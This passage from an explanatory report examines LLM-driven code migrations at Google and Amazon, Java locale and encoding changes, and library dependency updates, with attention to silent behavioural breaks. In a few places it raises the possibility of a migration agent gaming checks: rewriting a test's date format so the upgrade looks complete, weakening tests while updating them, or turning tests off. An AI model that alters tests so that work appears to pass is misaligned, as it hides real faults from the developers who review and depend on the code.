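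The instructions in a prompt can also introduce a difference. Google's prompt gives `Instant.MAX` as the equivalent of a Joda-Time instant built from the largest 64-bit integer, which programs can use to mean "never". The Joda-Time value falls in the year 292,278,994 and `Instant.MAX` in the year 1,000,000,000. That difference is harmless by itself, but the prompt also has the model replace `getMillis()` with `toEpochMilli()`. Joda-Time's `getMillis()` returns the original integer, while java.time's `toEpochMilli()` throws an exception because the number of milliseconds is too large for a `long`. A program that saves "never expires" as a number of milliseconds would therefore crash after a migration that followed both instructions.

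The ThreeTen project's add-on to java.time has a closer substitute for `Interval`, a class of the same name that also includes its start and excludes its end. Using it would avoid the choice of range but add another dependency.

### The estimated saving and the missing links

Nikolov and colleagues estimate that, for small clusters, the system saved about 89% of the time people would have needed. Technical leads made this estimate by comparing several changes with their earlier experience of doing the work by hand, without a timed comparison. Engineers also valued the list of places to change and found most of the model's mistakes easy to fix. The migration was still in progress, and the estimate excludes the very large clusters, for which engineers had to plan the order of changes and coordinate with reviewers.

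The system sometimes missed connections between components that use Guice, a dependency-injection library. A class lists the types of objects it needs, and Guice supplies them when the program starts, following instructions in a separate file. The class and the code that creates the object don't have to mention each other, so the cross-reference graph may have no link between them.

Suppose the shop's opening time reaches a class in this way. If the system migrates the file that supplies the time but not the class, both files still compile. When the program starts, Guice looks for a Joda-Time instant, finds none and stops with an error. Any test that starts the program in the usual way would reveal this. A wrong range boundary is harder to notice because the program keeps running and produces plausible totals. Google was extending its search to cover Guice, where it expected to find most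 of the missing references.

### Moving models from TensorFlow to JAX

A machine-learning model uses arithmetic to turn inputs, such as facts about a viewer and a video, into predictions. Its code arranges that arithmetic in layers, and training adjusts the numbers it uses, called parameters or weights. Google created TensorFlow to write such models but is now standardizing on JAX, which works better with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) chips. It still has thousands of TensorFlow models, and rewriting them by hand would take hundreds of years of expert work, according to Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues.

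A TensorFlow layer can keep running averages of its inputs and update them itself, but a JAX function keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to pass the averages in and collect the new ones afterwards. Engineers therefore have to restructure the code. They also have to rewrite some specialized operations that have no JAX equivalent.

Google's system divides the work among three agents: a planner, an orchestrator that assigns the steps, and a coder. The planner starts with the model's main file and the files it uses directly. It drafts a plan, identifies gaps and requests the files that would fill them, then repeats the process with those files. The plan puts code with no unmigrated dependencies first, then the code that depends on it, so that each step can produce something that builds. Each step lists the files to read and write, the earlier steps it depends on, and a condition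 the result must meet.

If a step fails, the orchestrator decides whether to retry it, skip it or stop. The coder receives a summary of all earlier changes so it does not undo them or write the same function twice.

The agents get task knowledge from playbooks, text files of instructions and examples. One covers the tools for working in Google's repository, another coding style, and another the differences between TensorFlow and JAX. Gemini wrote the last one from the frameworks' official documentation. A separate playbook covers a particular team's conventions, such as YouTube's. To write YouTube's, an agent compared the old and new code of two YouTube models that people had already migrated, and a language model drew general rules from the matching parts. An engineer supervised the process, mainly to review problems caused by differences between the frameworks.

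### Defaults that the code does not mention

Many differences between TensorFlow and JAX are in their default settings. A leaky ReLU, for example, is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope. In the *LeakyReLU* layer of Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most programmers use to define layers, the slope defaults to 0.3. In JAX, it defaults to 0.01. Migrating a call that relies on the default therefore changes the output for an input of −3 from −0.9 to −0.03, even though the two calls look almost the same.

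Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing through a layer so that their average is close to 0 and their standard deviation close to 1. It subtracts the average and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default ε is 0.001 in Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* and 0.00001 in Flax, the library that Google uses to define neural networks in JAX. How much this matters depends on the data:

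| Variance of the inputs | Keras divides by | Flax divides by | Flax's result is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0005 | 1.000005 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 0.1049 | 0.1001 | 4.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0332 | 0.0105 | 216% |

Engineers often test a layer with random inputs whose variance is about 1. With these inputs, the difference between the old and new libraries' outputs is easy to mistake for rounding error, but it would be much larger for a layer whose real inputs barely vary.

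Both libraries document these defaults, but the model's code never contains 0.3 or 0.001. Its developers may not have known that they were relying on those values, although training adjusted every weight to suit them. If engineers copy the trained weights into a JAX model with other defaults, its predictions will change. Google's playbook describes such differences, and the before-and-after example that Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues give explicitly sets the slope and ε to the old values.

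The example leaves another default unchanged. Before training, a framework fills each layer with random weights. Keras' Dense layer uses Glorot uniform initialization, while Flax uses LeCun normal. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 64 outputs, the initial Keras weights have a standard deviation 37% larger. This difference matters only when someone trains the new model from scratch. Comparing the outputs of the two versions cannot reveal it, because engineers copy the old weights into the new model for that comparison.

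### An error in the printed example

The same example also contains a change that its comments do not mention. The original model has one dense layer, which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds an offset b to each output. Batch normalization follows, with an adjustable scale γ and offset β. During training, the program adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, a single number that measures the model's errors. The penalty helps keep the model from fitting its training data too closely.

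The TensorFlow version sets an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴ on the dense layer's weights. Keras' *Layer weight regularizers* defines this as the setting multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. The JAX version adds up the squares of every parameter in the model, halves the sum and multiplies it by 10⁻⁴. As Flax's *Batch normalization* shows, the parameters of such a model include the offsets and the batch-normalization scale as well as the weights. The two penalties are therefore:

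- **TensorFlow:** 10⁻⁴ × ΣW²
- **JAX, as printed:** ½ × 10⁻⁴ × (ΣW² + Σb² + Σγ² + Σβ²)

The new version halves the penalty on the weights and adds penalties on b, γ and β. The penalty on b hardly matters, because batch normalization subtracts any constant offset, but the penalty on γ pulls the scale toward zero throughout training. In a model with hundreds of layers, the same line of code would penalize every layer's parameters.

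The factor of one half may come from another TensorFlow function. TensorFlow's *tf.nn.l2_loss* computes half the sum of the squares, so a programmer or a language model that has seen both conventions could easily mix them up. To match the original, the new code needs only the dense layer's weights and no factor of one half:

```python
l2_loss = jnp.sum(jnp.square(params['Dense_0']['kernel']))
```

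A test could easily miss the error. The penalty affects only training, so two models with the same weights still give the same predictions. Comparing the penalties before training might not reveal the error either. The layer has 64 outputs, and every γ starts at 1 and every offset at 0, so the new penalty starts at ½ × 10⁻⁴ × (ΣW² + 64). The squares of Flax's default starting weights for this layer happen to add up to about 64, however many inputs it has, so the old and new formulas both give about 0.0064. But their gradients with respect to the weights differ by a factor of two, so the models start to diverge at the first training step.

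The example is a short illustration, and nothing suggests that the same line is in a YouTube model. But it shows how such an error can remain in code that experts have reviewed and commented on line by line.

### The test on six YouTube models

Google tested the system on six YouTube models that it had not used to write the playbooks. For each one, engineers wrote a checklist of what the JAX version had to contain, such as a separate set of layers for each prediction or a correction for bias. A language model then read the JAX code and marked each item as present or missing. It could not see the TensorFlow version, so it had to look for the listed logic instead of comparing the two versions.

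Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues tried four configurations, all using Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each more than ten times on every model. The scores are the average share of checklist items present:

| Model (approximate number of layers) | One agent | One agent with all playbooks | Three agents without the YouTube playbook | Three agents with all playbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 (20) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
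| Small 2 (17) | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Medium 1 (40) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Medium 2 (40) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Large 1 (250) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Large 2 (130) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

All of this code built, including the versions of Large 1 that contained only 9% of what they needed. The single agent usually got the overall structure right but left out loss functions, accuracy metrics, and rules for weighting the training examples, and a missing loss function does not stop the rest of the code from compiling.

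The playbooks helped only when combined with the planner and orchestrator. When a single agent received them, its instructions grew by about 3,000 lines, and it often wrote only a skeleton of the model. The three-agent versions took three to five times as long. Even the best configuration left out more than a third of the items for the two largest models, so people still had much to add.

Google measured the speed-up on only two models. In each case an expert had already migrated the model by hand, and Google compared that time with the time an expert needed to review and repair the system's version until it could be trained to equal quality:

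| Model | By hand | With the system | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 layers | About 16 hours | About 2 hours | 8 times |
| 250 layers | About 32 hours | About 5 hours | 6.4 times |

The comparison understates the benefit because the system wrote unit tests and the people working by hand did not. It may also overstate the benefit if the two models compared are the same two that the YouTube playbook came from, since the system would then have had the experts' solutions to draw on. The paper does not state whether they are the same. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because the manual work was short and reading the generated code took a fixed amount of time.

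### How Google checked that the models behave the same

Google's blog post and its research paper give different impressions of how Google checks the code. Rogers and Ranganathan write that Google verifies each unit of code mathematically, using gradient ascent to find the largest error between the old layer and the new one. Gradient ascent starts with some input and repeatedly calculates and makes a small change to it that would increase the difference between the two layers' outputs.

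This is a better test than random inputs alone, but it does not prove that two layers are equivalent. For example, if the search for the leaky ReLU starts at 2, both versions return 2. They still agree after small changes in either direction, so the search stays there and reports an error of zero. If it starts at −1, it finds a difference of 0.29 that grows as the input becomes more negative. A search from many starting points would find this mistake quickly, but in a layer with thousands of inputs the affected region may be much smaller. A search that compares outputs also cannot find an incorrect training penalty.

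The paper, which came out two months before the post, does not mention gradient ascent. The researchers compared outputs for their open-source models but found the method hard to scale to YouTube's. Engineers had to specify the names and structure of the new code in advance so that the tests could call it. Moving the weights and other stored values between frameworks could be as difficult as the migration itself. Because the frameworks round and combine operations differently, a small discrepancy did not always indicate a mistake. The coding agent still wrote its own comparison tests, which helped it fix mismatched types and shapes even when the numbers never fully agreed.

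Both accounts may be accurate, since Google could check single layers this way without having a test for a whole model. But the scores in the table come from the checklists, which Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues say mainly measure completeness. They also say a perfect score does not guarantee correct code. For example, code with a slope of either 0.3 or 0.01 would satisfy a checklist item that asks for a leaky ReLU after the dense layer.

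Other researchers have had more success with numerical comparison on smaller programs. Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, moved code to JAX from PyTorch, another popular framework. Their system runs the original code, records its weights, inputs and outputs, and makes the agent revise its version until the numbers match. In the final evaluation, ten of 11 neural-network components matched. When the agent had only written instructions and error messages, eight compiled but three matched. Of ten whole repositories, four matched fully, and the lowest result was 57%, on an image-recognition model from Facebook.

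*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares how the old and new models train, which could expose an error like the altered penalty. The benchmark has 63 migrations from PyTorch to JAX. The researchers' own correct solution scored 0.980 out of 1, while the best of 20 combinations of existing agents and models scored 0.676. Many of the agents' programs had the required structure but produced different numbers or trained differently. When the researchers had one agent repeatedly compare its work with the running original, its score rose from 0.649 to 0.723.

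Many of the YouTube models were not yet in use when Google published its results, so Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues could not count subtle errors that appear only in production. They expect some debugging because of what they call "infra-overfitting", in which a model relies on quirks of its old framework. The dependent here is the trained model, whose weights may compensate for a quirk that no engineer noticed. Even a translation that follows the documentation exactly can therefore make the model's predictions worse.

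## Automated Java version upgrades at Amazon

A Java program depends on the release of Java it runs on. Each release of the Java Development Kit (JDK) contains a compiler, a standard library and the software that runs the compiled program. Moving to a newer release can therefore change how all of a company's Java programs print dates, read files and do anything else they rely on Java for. Many companies put off upgrading. When Amazon began moving its applications to Java 17, released in 2021, tens of thousands of them were still on Java 8, from 2014, or Java 11, from 2018.

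Amazon built a tool for upgrading Java versions that combines conventional rewriting rules with language models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, also offers the tool to customers. In 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, credited the tool with saving 4,500 years of developers' work.

### How the tool upgrades a program

According to AWS's *How Amazon Q Developer transforms code for Java language upgrades* (2026), the tool first builds the project on the developer's machine with the old version of Java. It then sends the source code, libraries and build logs to AWS's servers, builds the project again there and draws up a plan. The plan lists new library versions, major code changes, and replacements for deprecated functions, which Java's developers advise against using and may later remove.

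The tool then makes the changes in stages. After each stage it builds the program on the developer's machine, runs the existing unit tests and uses any errors to revise the code. At the end the developer gets a summary and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. Nothing in the project changes until the developer accepts the diff. If the new version still does not build, the developer has to finish the upgrade.

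The tool is designed to make only the changes a program needs to work on the new Java version, and a second run can then update the remaining libraries. Separating the two steps makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. But the first run may still upgrade about 30 popular libraries and frameworks to new major versions, each of which can introduce behavior changes.

AWS's *Upgrading Java versions with Amazon Q Developer* says that the project must use the build tool Maven and build within 55 minutes. It also warns that the upgrade will fail if a unit test connects to a database on the company's private network. AWS's description of the process contradicts this warning, since it gives access to private resources as a reason for building locally. A team that removed such tests because of the warning might lose its only tests that read real stored data.

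### What the rules do and what the model does

The tool takes some of its rules from OpenRewrite. In the launch announcement, *Upgrade your Java applications with Amazon Q Code Transformation (preview)*, AWS explains that it needed language models for the many less common libraries whose new versions are incompatible with the old ones. The announcement does not break down the edits by method, but AWS's *Three ways Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation accelerates Java upgrades* has an example in which rules and a language model could each make some of the edits.

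In the example, a program loads a security certificate using the outdated package `javax.security.cert`. A simple rule can change the package name to `java.security.cert`, but the class of the same name in the new package has no `getInstance` method, so the program stops compiling. A model uses the compiler error to rewrite the line so that it gets the certificate from a different class, `CertificateFactory`.

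*Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration* (M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai, 2024) includes the log of an upgrade to an open-source program for flash sales. The tool changed the Java version to 17, but the program failed to compile because part of it could not read a class. The tool then set every component of the Spring Boot framework to version 2.5.0 and tried again. The compiler could not find JUnit, so the tool added it. The program then compiled, and the log marks the migration as complete. However, the command in the log, `mvn clean compile`, does not run tests, so it could not have revealed a behavioral breaking change.

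### A replacement that changes the output

One of AWS's own examples changes unwritten behavior. The old code calls a class internal to Java, which Java 9 removed:

```java
new sun.misc.BASE64Encoder().encode(bytes)
```

The tool replaces it with the official equivalent:

```java
Base64.getEncoder().encodeToString(bytes)
```

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as a picture, as plain text. Both lines of code produce it, but the old class adds a line break after every 76 characters and the new one adds none. Since 76 characters hold 57 bytes, the outputs match for data up to 56 bytes and differ for anything longer, so a test that encodes a short password will pass despite the change.

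The difference matters if a program compares new output with stored output, perhaps to check whether a document has changed. It also matters if the upgrade replaces the old decoder with `Base64.getDecoder()`, which throws an exception when it finds a line break. The program could then fail to read longer records saved before the upgrade. Another official decoder, `Base64.getMimeDecoder()`, ignores line breaks and can read both old and new records. The compiler finds every call to the removed class, but it does not detect the difference in line breaks.

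### From Amazon Q Developer to AWS Transform

AWS launched the tool in late 2023 as Amazon Q Code Transformation and made it generally available in April 2024 as part of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. AWS stopped accepting new customers for the assistant on May 15, 2026 and will end support for its editor plug-ins and paid subscriptions on April 30, 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. Kiro, a coding environment, replaces the assistant, but AWS now directs customers with Java upgrades to a separate service, AWS Transform custom.

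AWS's *Change log* dates the general release of that service to December 1, 2025. By May 2026, developers could also use AWS Transform from Kiro and from rival coding tools such as Claude, Cursor and Codex. The old tool can upgrade programs from Java 8, 11, 17 or 21 to Java 17 or 21. AWS's current catalog includes upgrades between any two Java versions, with any build system.

The new service works as an agent. The developer describes the upgrade in a short file, which can include requests in plain English, such as keeping the program compatible with the company's own login system. The agent proposes a plan and revises it in response to comments. Once the developer approves the plan, the agent edits the code on a separate branch and runs a final build. It also keeps notes on what worked, such as how to resolve a conflict between two libraries, and uses them in the same customer's later upgrades,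 so a mistake in the notes could spread to other programs.

The customer largely decides what counts as success. According to AWS's instructions, the configuration file can name the commands that build and test the program, and if it does not, the agent tries to infer the build command. If the chosen command only compiles the code, an upgrade counts as successful when the code compiles. The agent also updates the tests for the new Java version. Some of these edits are necessary, but others could weaken the tests, so FreshBrew, a benchmark of Java migration agents, also checks test coverage.

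AWS advertises an "efficacy rate" of up to 85% for its ready-made upgrades, including those for Java. That is a maximum, so the typical rate could be much lower.

### Checking the 4,500 years

Amazon announced its results in August 2024. Digiday reported from the company's earnings call that it had moved 30,000 applications from Java 8 or 11 to Java 17, and Cloud Wars quotes Jassy as saying "over 30,000". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a longer statement in which Jassy made four claims:

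- The average time to upgrade an application fell from a typical 50 developer-days to a few hours.
- Amazon saved an estimated 4,500 developer-years of work.
- It upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months.
- Its developers shipped 79% of the automatically generated code reviews (Amazon's term for proposed changes) without editing them.

Assuming 250 working days a year, 4,500 years is 1.125 million days, or 37.5 days for each of 30,000 applications. That is lower than Jassy's 50 days but 12 to 19 times the estimate in the launch announcement, where AWS wrote that developers "could spend two to three days upgrading each application".

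A third baseline comes from an AWS customer, a financial services firm. AWS's *Accelerate application upgrades with Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation* reports that the firm upgraded 20 applications in a two-day workshop and cut upgrade time by 42%, an average saving of 24 hours per application. A manual upgrade would therefore have taken about 57 hours, or roughly seven working days.

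| Source of the baseline | Manual work per application | Total for 30,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's launch announcement | 2 to 3 days | 240 to 360 years |
| The financial services firm | About 7 days | About 860 years |
| Implied by the 4,500 years | 37.5 days | 4,500 years |
| Jassy's typical upgrade | 50 days | 6,000 years |

These totals assume that the tool saves all the manual work. If it had saved Amazon only 24 hours per application, the firm's figure, the total would be 360 years.

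*Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* explains that AWS counted the dependencies it had migrated and assumed each would take a developer "a day or more" by hand. An average of 37 or 38 dependencies per application, at a day each, would produce the published total, and many applications have dozens. AWS calls the estimate conservative.

Differences between applications could account for part of the gap. The launch announcement describes five people who upgraded 1,000 applications in two days, averaging ten minutes each. AWS later described what seems to be the same group of applications as "carefully chosen", with fewer than ten dependencies each and few code changes required. If the two to three days also referred to applications like these, one with nine dependencies that took 2.5 days would need 0.28 days per dependency. At that rate, an application with 37.5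 dependencies would take about 10 days, and 30,000 of them would take about 1,250 years, still far below the headline figure. The launch announcement also mentions manual upgrades that take "days or weeks", so AWS did not have a single baseline even then.

Counting dependencies also tends to inflate the saving. A developer who spends a day learning how to replace an old testing library will need much less time in the next application that uses it, but the method counts a full day every time. It would also count an optional upgrade as a day saved, even if nobody would have made it by hand. For example, AWS notes that Spring Boot 2.7 is compatible with Java 17, but the tool can move a program to version 3.2.

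Without the tool, Amazon probably would not have done 30,000 separate manual upgrades. AWS attributes the saving of 4,500 years to "over a thousand developers", so if there were exactly a thousand, each would have saved four and a half years of work. Amazon might instead have upgraded fewer applications or written more rules. AWS gives no comparison with rules alone, which would show how much of the saving came from the language model. The evidence supports a saving of several hundred years, or perhaps one or two thousand, but the 4,500 figure depends on assumptions that AWS has not backed up with timed upgrades.

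The 79% is easier to interpret, but it too depends on which applications Amazon chose. A central team estimated the tool's chance of success on each application, used the estimates to choose which to include, and assigned the upgrades to the applications' owners with a deadline. In Google's identifier project, developers left 48% of the model's changes unedited, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Amazon has not reported how many of its unedited changes later caused a fault.

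The $260 million in annual savings has a more solid basis because AWS counted the machines it could remove once its programs ran faster. But those savings come from Java 17, so a manual upgrade would also have produced them, though later.

### Dates, currencies and the month of September

Java's developers describe planned changes in documents called JDK Enhancement Proposals (JEPs). Sato and Buckley (2014), in *JEP 252*, cover the data that Java uses to write dates, numbers and names in the style of each country. Java 8 used its own data from the 1990s by default. Java 9 switched to the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), a shared collection that all major operating systems use, and many formats changed:

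| Example | Java 8 | Java 9 |
|---|---|---|
| British date | 15-Mar-2024 | 15 Mar 2024 |
| German day and month | 19 Mär | 19 März |
| Italian price | € 100,00 | 100,00 € |

Suppose a British shop's program stores the date of each order as text. After moving from Java 8 to 17, the program still compiles because it calls the same functions as before. But the date format now uses spaces instead of hyphens, so the program throws an exception when it reads an old order. A test that saves a date and reads it back will pass because both steps use the new format.

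A test that contains a date such as "15-Mar-2024" will fail, as it should. But a developer or agent trying to make the tests pass can replace the hyphens in the test with spaces. The upgrade then looks complete, and the shop discovers the problem when someone opens an old order.

Sato and Buckley suggest that the program could specify the old pattern itself, as `dd-MMM-yyyy`. On Java 17, the repaired program can read "15-Mar-2024" but not "15-Sep-2024". The letters `MMM` stand for the short name of the month, which still comes from the locale data, and Java 16 changed the British short form of September from "Sep" to "Sept". OpenJDK's *Remove legacy locale data (COMPAT, JRE) from the JDK* lists this among the problems that users had reported, along with a change to the thousands separator in Swiss numbers. A test would catch the September problem only if it read an old date from that month.

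A setting restores the old data, but Java 21 prints a warning about it and Java 23 ignores it. Teams can find many of the problems before upgrading by running their tests on Java 8 with the new data switched on. These tests will not reveal later changes such as "Sept", because Java 8 has an older edition of CLDR.

Java's locale data continues to change. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2024) warns that Java 20 adopted an edition with a "more sophisticated handling of spaces". In US-format times, the character before "PM" became a narrow no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space. A program that moves to Java 21 may therefore reject "2:35 PM" typed with an ordinary space.

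### Text files in an older encoding

A computer stores text as bytes, and a character set determines which bytes stand for which letters. When a program did not specify a character set, older versions of Java used the machine's default. *JEP 400* (Bateman and Sato, 2017) made UTF-8, the usual character set on the web, the default on all machines. The change arrived in Java 18, so it affects upgrades to Java 21 but not to Java 17.

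On many Windows machines in Western Europe, the old default was the windows-1252 character set, which stores "é" as a single byte that is invalid on its own in UTF-8. If a program on Java 21 reads an old customer file without specifying the character set, the name "José" typically becomes "Jos�". No error message appears, and if the program then saves the file, the original letter is lost.

Again the compiler gives no warning. Tests often miss the problem too, because most Linux machines already used UTF-8. If a company tests on Linux but runs the program on Windows, the upgrade changes the program's behavior only in production. Even on Windows, a test catches the problem only if it reads an old file containing an accented letter.

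OpenJDK recommends a trial run on the existing version of Java with the option `-Dfile.encoding=UTF-8`. The trial isn't much use unless it runs on the production operating system with real files. After the upgrade, the option `-Dfile.encoding=COMPAT` restores the old behavior. Naming the character set in the code wherever the program reads or writes a file is safer, because the result then doesn't depend on the machine or the Java version.

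### Access to Java's internal classes

Java's standard library contains internal classes that its developers never meant other programs to use. Many programs and libraries used them anyway, as Hyrum's law predicts. The Base64 encoder was one of these classes. JEP 403, which took effect in Java 17, blocked outside access to most of the remaining ones.

A program that refers to a closed or removed class by name no longer compiles. But a program can also use reflection to look up a class while running and change even its private fields, and the compiler cannot check such lookups. Java 9 to 15 allowed most of them by default and printed a warning, while Java 17 throws an exception.

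Any test that reaches the lookup will therefore fail with an error message that names the class. The lookup is often in an outside library, so the usual remedy is to upgrade that library. The tests can still miss the failure if none of them uses that feature of the library, or if they run with different settings from the live program. For example, the option `--add-opens` makes a chosen package accessible again. If a team adds it only to the command that runs its tests, the tests pass and the live program fails.

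An exception is easier to deal with than a changed letter in a customer's name, because it leaves a record of where the program stopped. But some libraries hide the exception by catching it and switching to a slower method, so the upgrade only slows the program down.

### How developers reviewed the tool's work

AWS's process relies on a developer to read the diff and decide whether to accept it. To see how well that works, M and colleagues, all at Amazon, watched 11 Java developers review upgrades from Java 8 to 17. Eight had done a Java migration before. Each spent 90 minutes with an open-source program that the tool had converted. Some received a version that compiled, and others received one that did not. The researchers left "successful migration" undefined to see what the developers would expect.

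Six of the 11 gave up on the review and started the upgrade from scratch. Checking library versions was particularly difficult because it took several web searches and the results sometimes disagreed. One of the six later concluded that the tool's incomplete changes had been correct. Another participant spent the session trying to fix errors from a change that the model had hallucinated, and didn't question the change until the interviewer asked about it.

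Several participants wanted test results before they would trust the code. One said that without those results, the tool could have turned off all the tests. Another said unit tests were not enough and asked for tests of the whole system, including its deployment. A third pointed out that code could compile and pass its tests but still use a library version with a known security flaw.

The study is too small to give reliable rates. The researchers also combined the results from the working and broken versions, so it is unclear how many people abandoned an upgrade that compiled. They deliberately chose unfamiliar programs. An application's owners would find the review easier and might know that it stores dates as text, but the diff would not show this, because the code that reads the dates can stay the same while Java changes.

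The few customer results AWS has published also involve considerable manual work. A large North American insurance company tried the tool on four applications it had selected as suitable. The company estimated that the tool did 36% of the work, and its developers did the rest to make the programs build and run correctly. The financial services firm spent about three weeks preparing for its two-day workshop, partly by upgrading internal libraries that several applications shared. AWS does not state whether the 24 hours saved per application account for this preparation.

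## Library updates and the programs that depend on them

Google's engineers could find and edit most of the code that used an identifier or a date class, but the maintainers of a public library usually can't see or edit the programs that depend on it. They publish a new release, and each dependent's owner decides whether to install it and what to repair.

If a new release removes a function, the owner of a dependent program gets an error message to start from. A behavioral breaking change may produce no error, so someone has to notice it before anyone can repair it. Most research on language models and library updates is about repair, so its success rates are little evidence of how often silent changes go unnoticed.

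### What a version number promises

Many maintainers use semantic versioning, or SemVer, to signal how risky an update is. A version such as 2.4.1 has a major, a minor and a patch number. Maintainers raise the patch number for bug fixes, the minor number for new features that don't break existing code, and the major number for changes that may break dependents. A developer on version 2.4.1 should therefore be able to install 2.4.2 or 2.5.0 without editing code, but should expect some work before moving to 3.0.0.

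Package managers, the programs that download libraries, rely on this promise. A project file can accept any version from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.5.0, and the package manager installs new releases in that range automatically. Most package managers do not check that a release is compatible, so each maintainer decides what counts as compatible. The promise covers only the library's public interface, so a patch release can change undocumented behavior, such as the order of results, without violating SemVer.

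Developers can avoid surprises by pinning a dependency, which means naming one exact version. GitHub did so after its code-review service failed in June 2026, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. The service had been taking the latest release of a dependency automatically. But a program with pinned dependencies gets no security fixes for them until someone changes the version number.

Estimates of how often "compatible" releases break dependent programs vary with what counts as a break. *Dependency updates unmasked*, a blog post by Moderne, which sells tools for automated code changes, reports that many minor releases and occasional patch releases contain breaking changes, but gives no rate. Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, cite an earlier finding that 75% of simulated library updates contained breaking changes but only a few caused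 an error. Most programs presumably use too little of a library to be affected by the change.

Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real updates to Java projects from two weeks in April 2020. For each one they compared the library's old and new source code, traced how the project used it, and judged whether the project's behavior might change. Their results by type of release are:

| Type of release | Updates | Safe | Unsafe | Project never used the library |
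|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Minor | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the 18 patch and minor releases were unsafe. The paper's text describes one of the unsafe major releases as minor, which would make the count three of 19. The sample is far too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests that minor releases are riskier than patches.

### Direct and transitive dependencies

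If an online shop uses an invoice library that uses a rounding library, the invoice library is a direct dependency of the shop and the rounding library is a transitive one. The 521 Java projects in Hejderup and Gousios's main sample had a median of seven direct and 16 transitive dependencies.

Now suppose the rounding library stops rounding halves up and starts rounding them to the nearest even digit. A tax of €0.125 becomes €0.12 instead of €0.13. The shop's invoices change even though its own code and the invoice library's code are the same as before, and its developers may never have heard of the rounding library.

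*Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) found that updates to transitive dependencies could break a program even when they followed SemVer. Libraries fewer layers below the program were more likely to cause a break, and those more than six layers down rarely did. The study looked at changes to library interfaces, so it does not show how many layers away a silent change, such as the new rounding rule, can affect a program.

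### What update bots check

Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate watch for new releases and open a pull request that changes the version number. The project's build and tests then run as for any other change. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) lists release notes, compilation failures and regression tests as the usual ways developers detect an incompatible update, but nobody reads the release notes if a company lets a bot merge its own pull requests.

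Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* introduces a 2026 talk by Niklas Gustavsson, the company's chief architect. According to Sozai's transcript, which has the same title, Spotify has merged 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them without human involvement. The system that makes these changes predates Spotify's use of AI. It works well for simple changes, such as a new version number, but less well for complex ones.

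In September 2026, Spotify reported that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks but failed after release, affecting users. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident from Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) adds that Spotify has since revised its testing, automated maintenance and ability to roll back releases.

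### How much of a library the tests reach

Hejderup and Gousios measured how well a project's own tests would protect it from a bad update. They chose 521 Java projects that displayed badges for testing or code quality, so typical projects may do worse. They listed every call from each project's code into a library and recorded which of those calls ran during the tests.

A test can run a function without checking its result, so the researchers also planted faults. In 262 of the projects, they made small changes to library functions, such as replacing a plus sign with another operator or `>` with `!=`, and reran the tests, repeating this 1,122,420 times. The libraries' interfaces stayed the same, so the experiment concerns silent changes.

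| Average across projects | Direct dependencies | Transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls that the tests run | 55% | 26% |
| Planted faults that the tests detect | 47% | 35% |
| Planted faults that Uppdatera detects | 74% | 64% |

The detection rates overstate how well the tests catch faults, because Hejderup and Gousios planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran. Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough estimate that, across all the library code a project uses, its tests would detect about 26% of faults in direct dependencies and 9% in transitive ones. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the list of calls includes some that can never happen. Unlike planted faults, the changes in a real release are usually deliberate, and most do no harm.

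The researchers built a tool, Uppdatera, that compares the old and new library code, lists the functions that changed, and searches for a chain of calls from the project to any of them. It can find changes that no test reaches, but it misses functions that a program looks up while running, as programs built with Spring and Guice often do.

On the 22 real updates, the tests missed three of the four unsafe ones. Uppdatera flagged all four but also raised false alarms on seven of the 15 safe updates, often because someone had tidied a function without changing its result. The project's maintainers confirmed one of the problems the tests missed, a change in how Apache Commons Lang, a popular library, calculated the similarity of two pieces of text. A program that treats two names as the same above a certain score could then merge different people's records.

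### How a model repairs a failed update

Luo and colleagues describe a typical small repair. Dependabot moved a JavaScript project from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 of glob, a library that finds files by pattern. The new version no longer offered its main function in the old way, so a developer had to change the import and the call:

```javascript
// Before
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {

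// After
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

A language model needs the failing code and the error message to make this edit. The message identifies what is missing but often doesn't identify what replaced it, so the model may also receive a changelog, a migration guide, or a diff of the two library versions. An agent can look these up itself, then edit, build and test the code in a loop, as Google's and Amazon's systems do.

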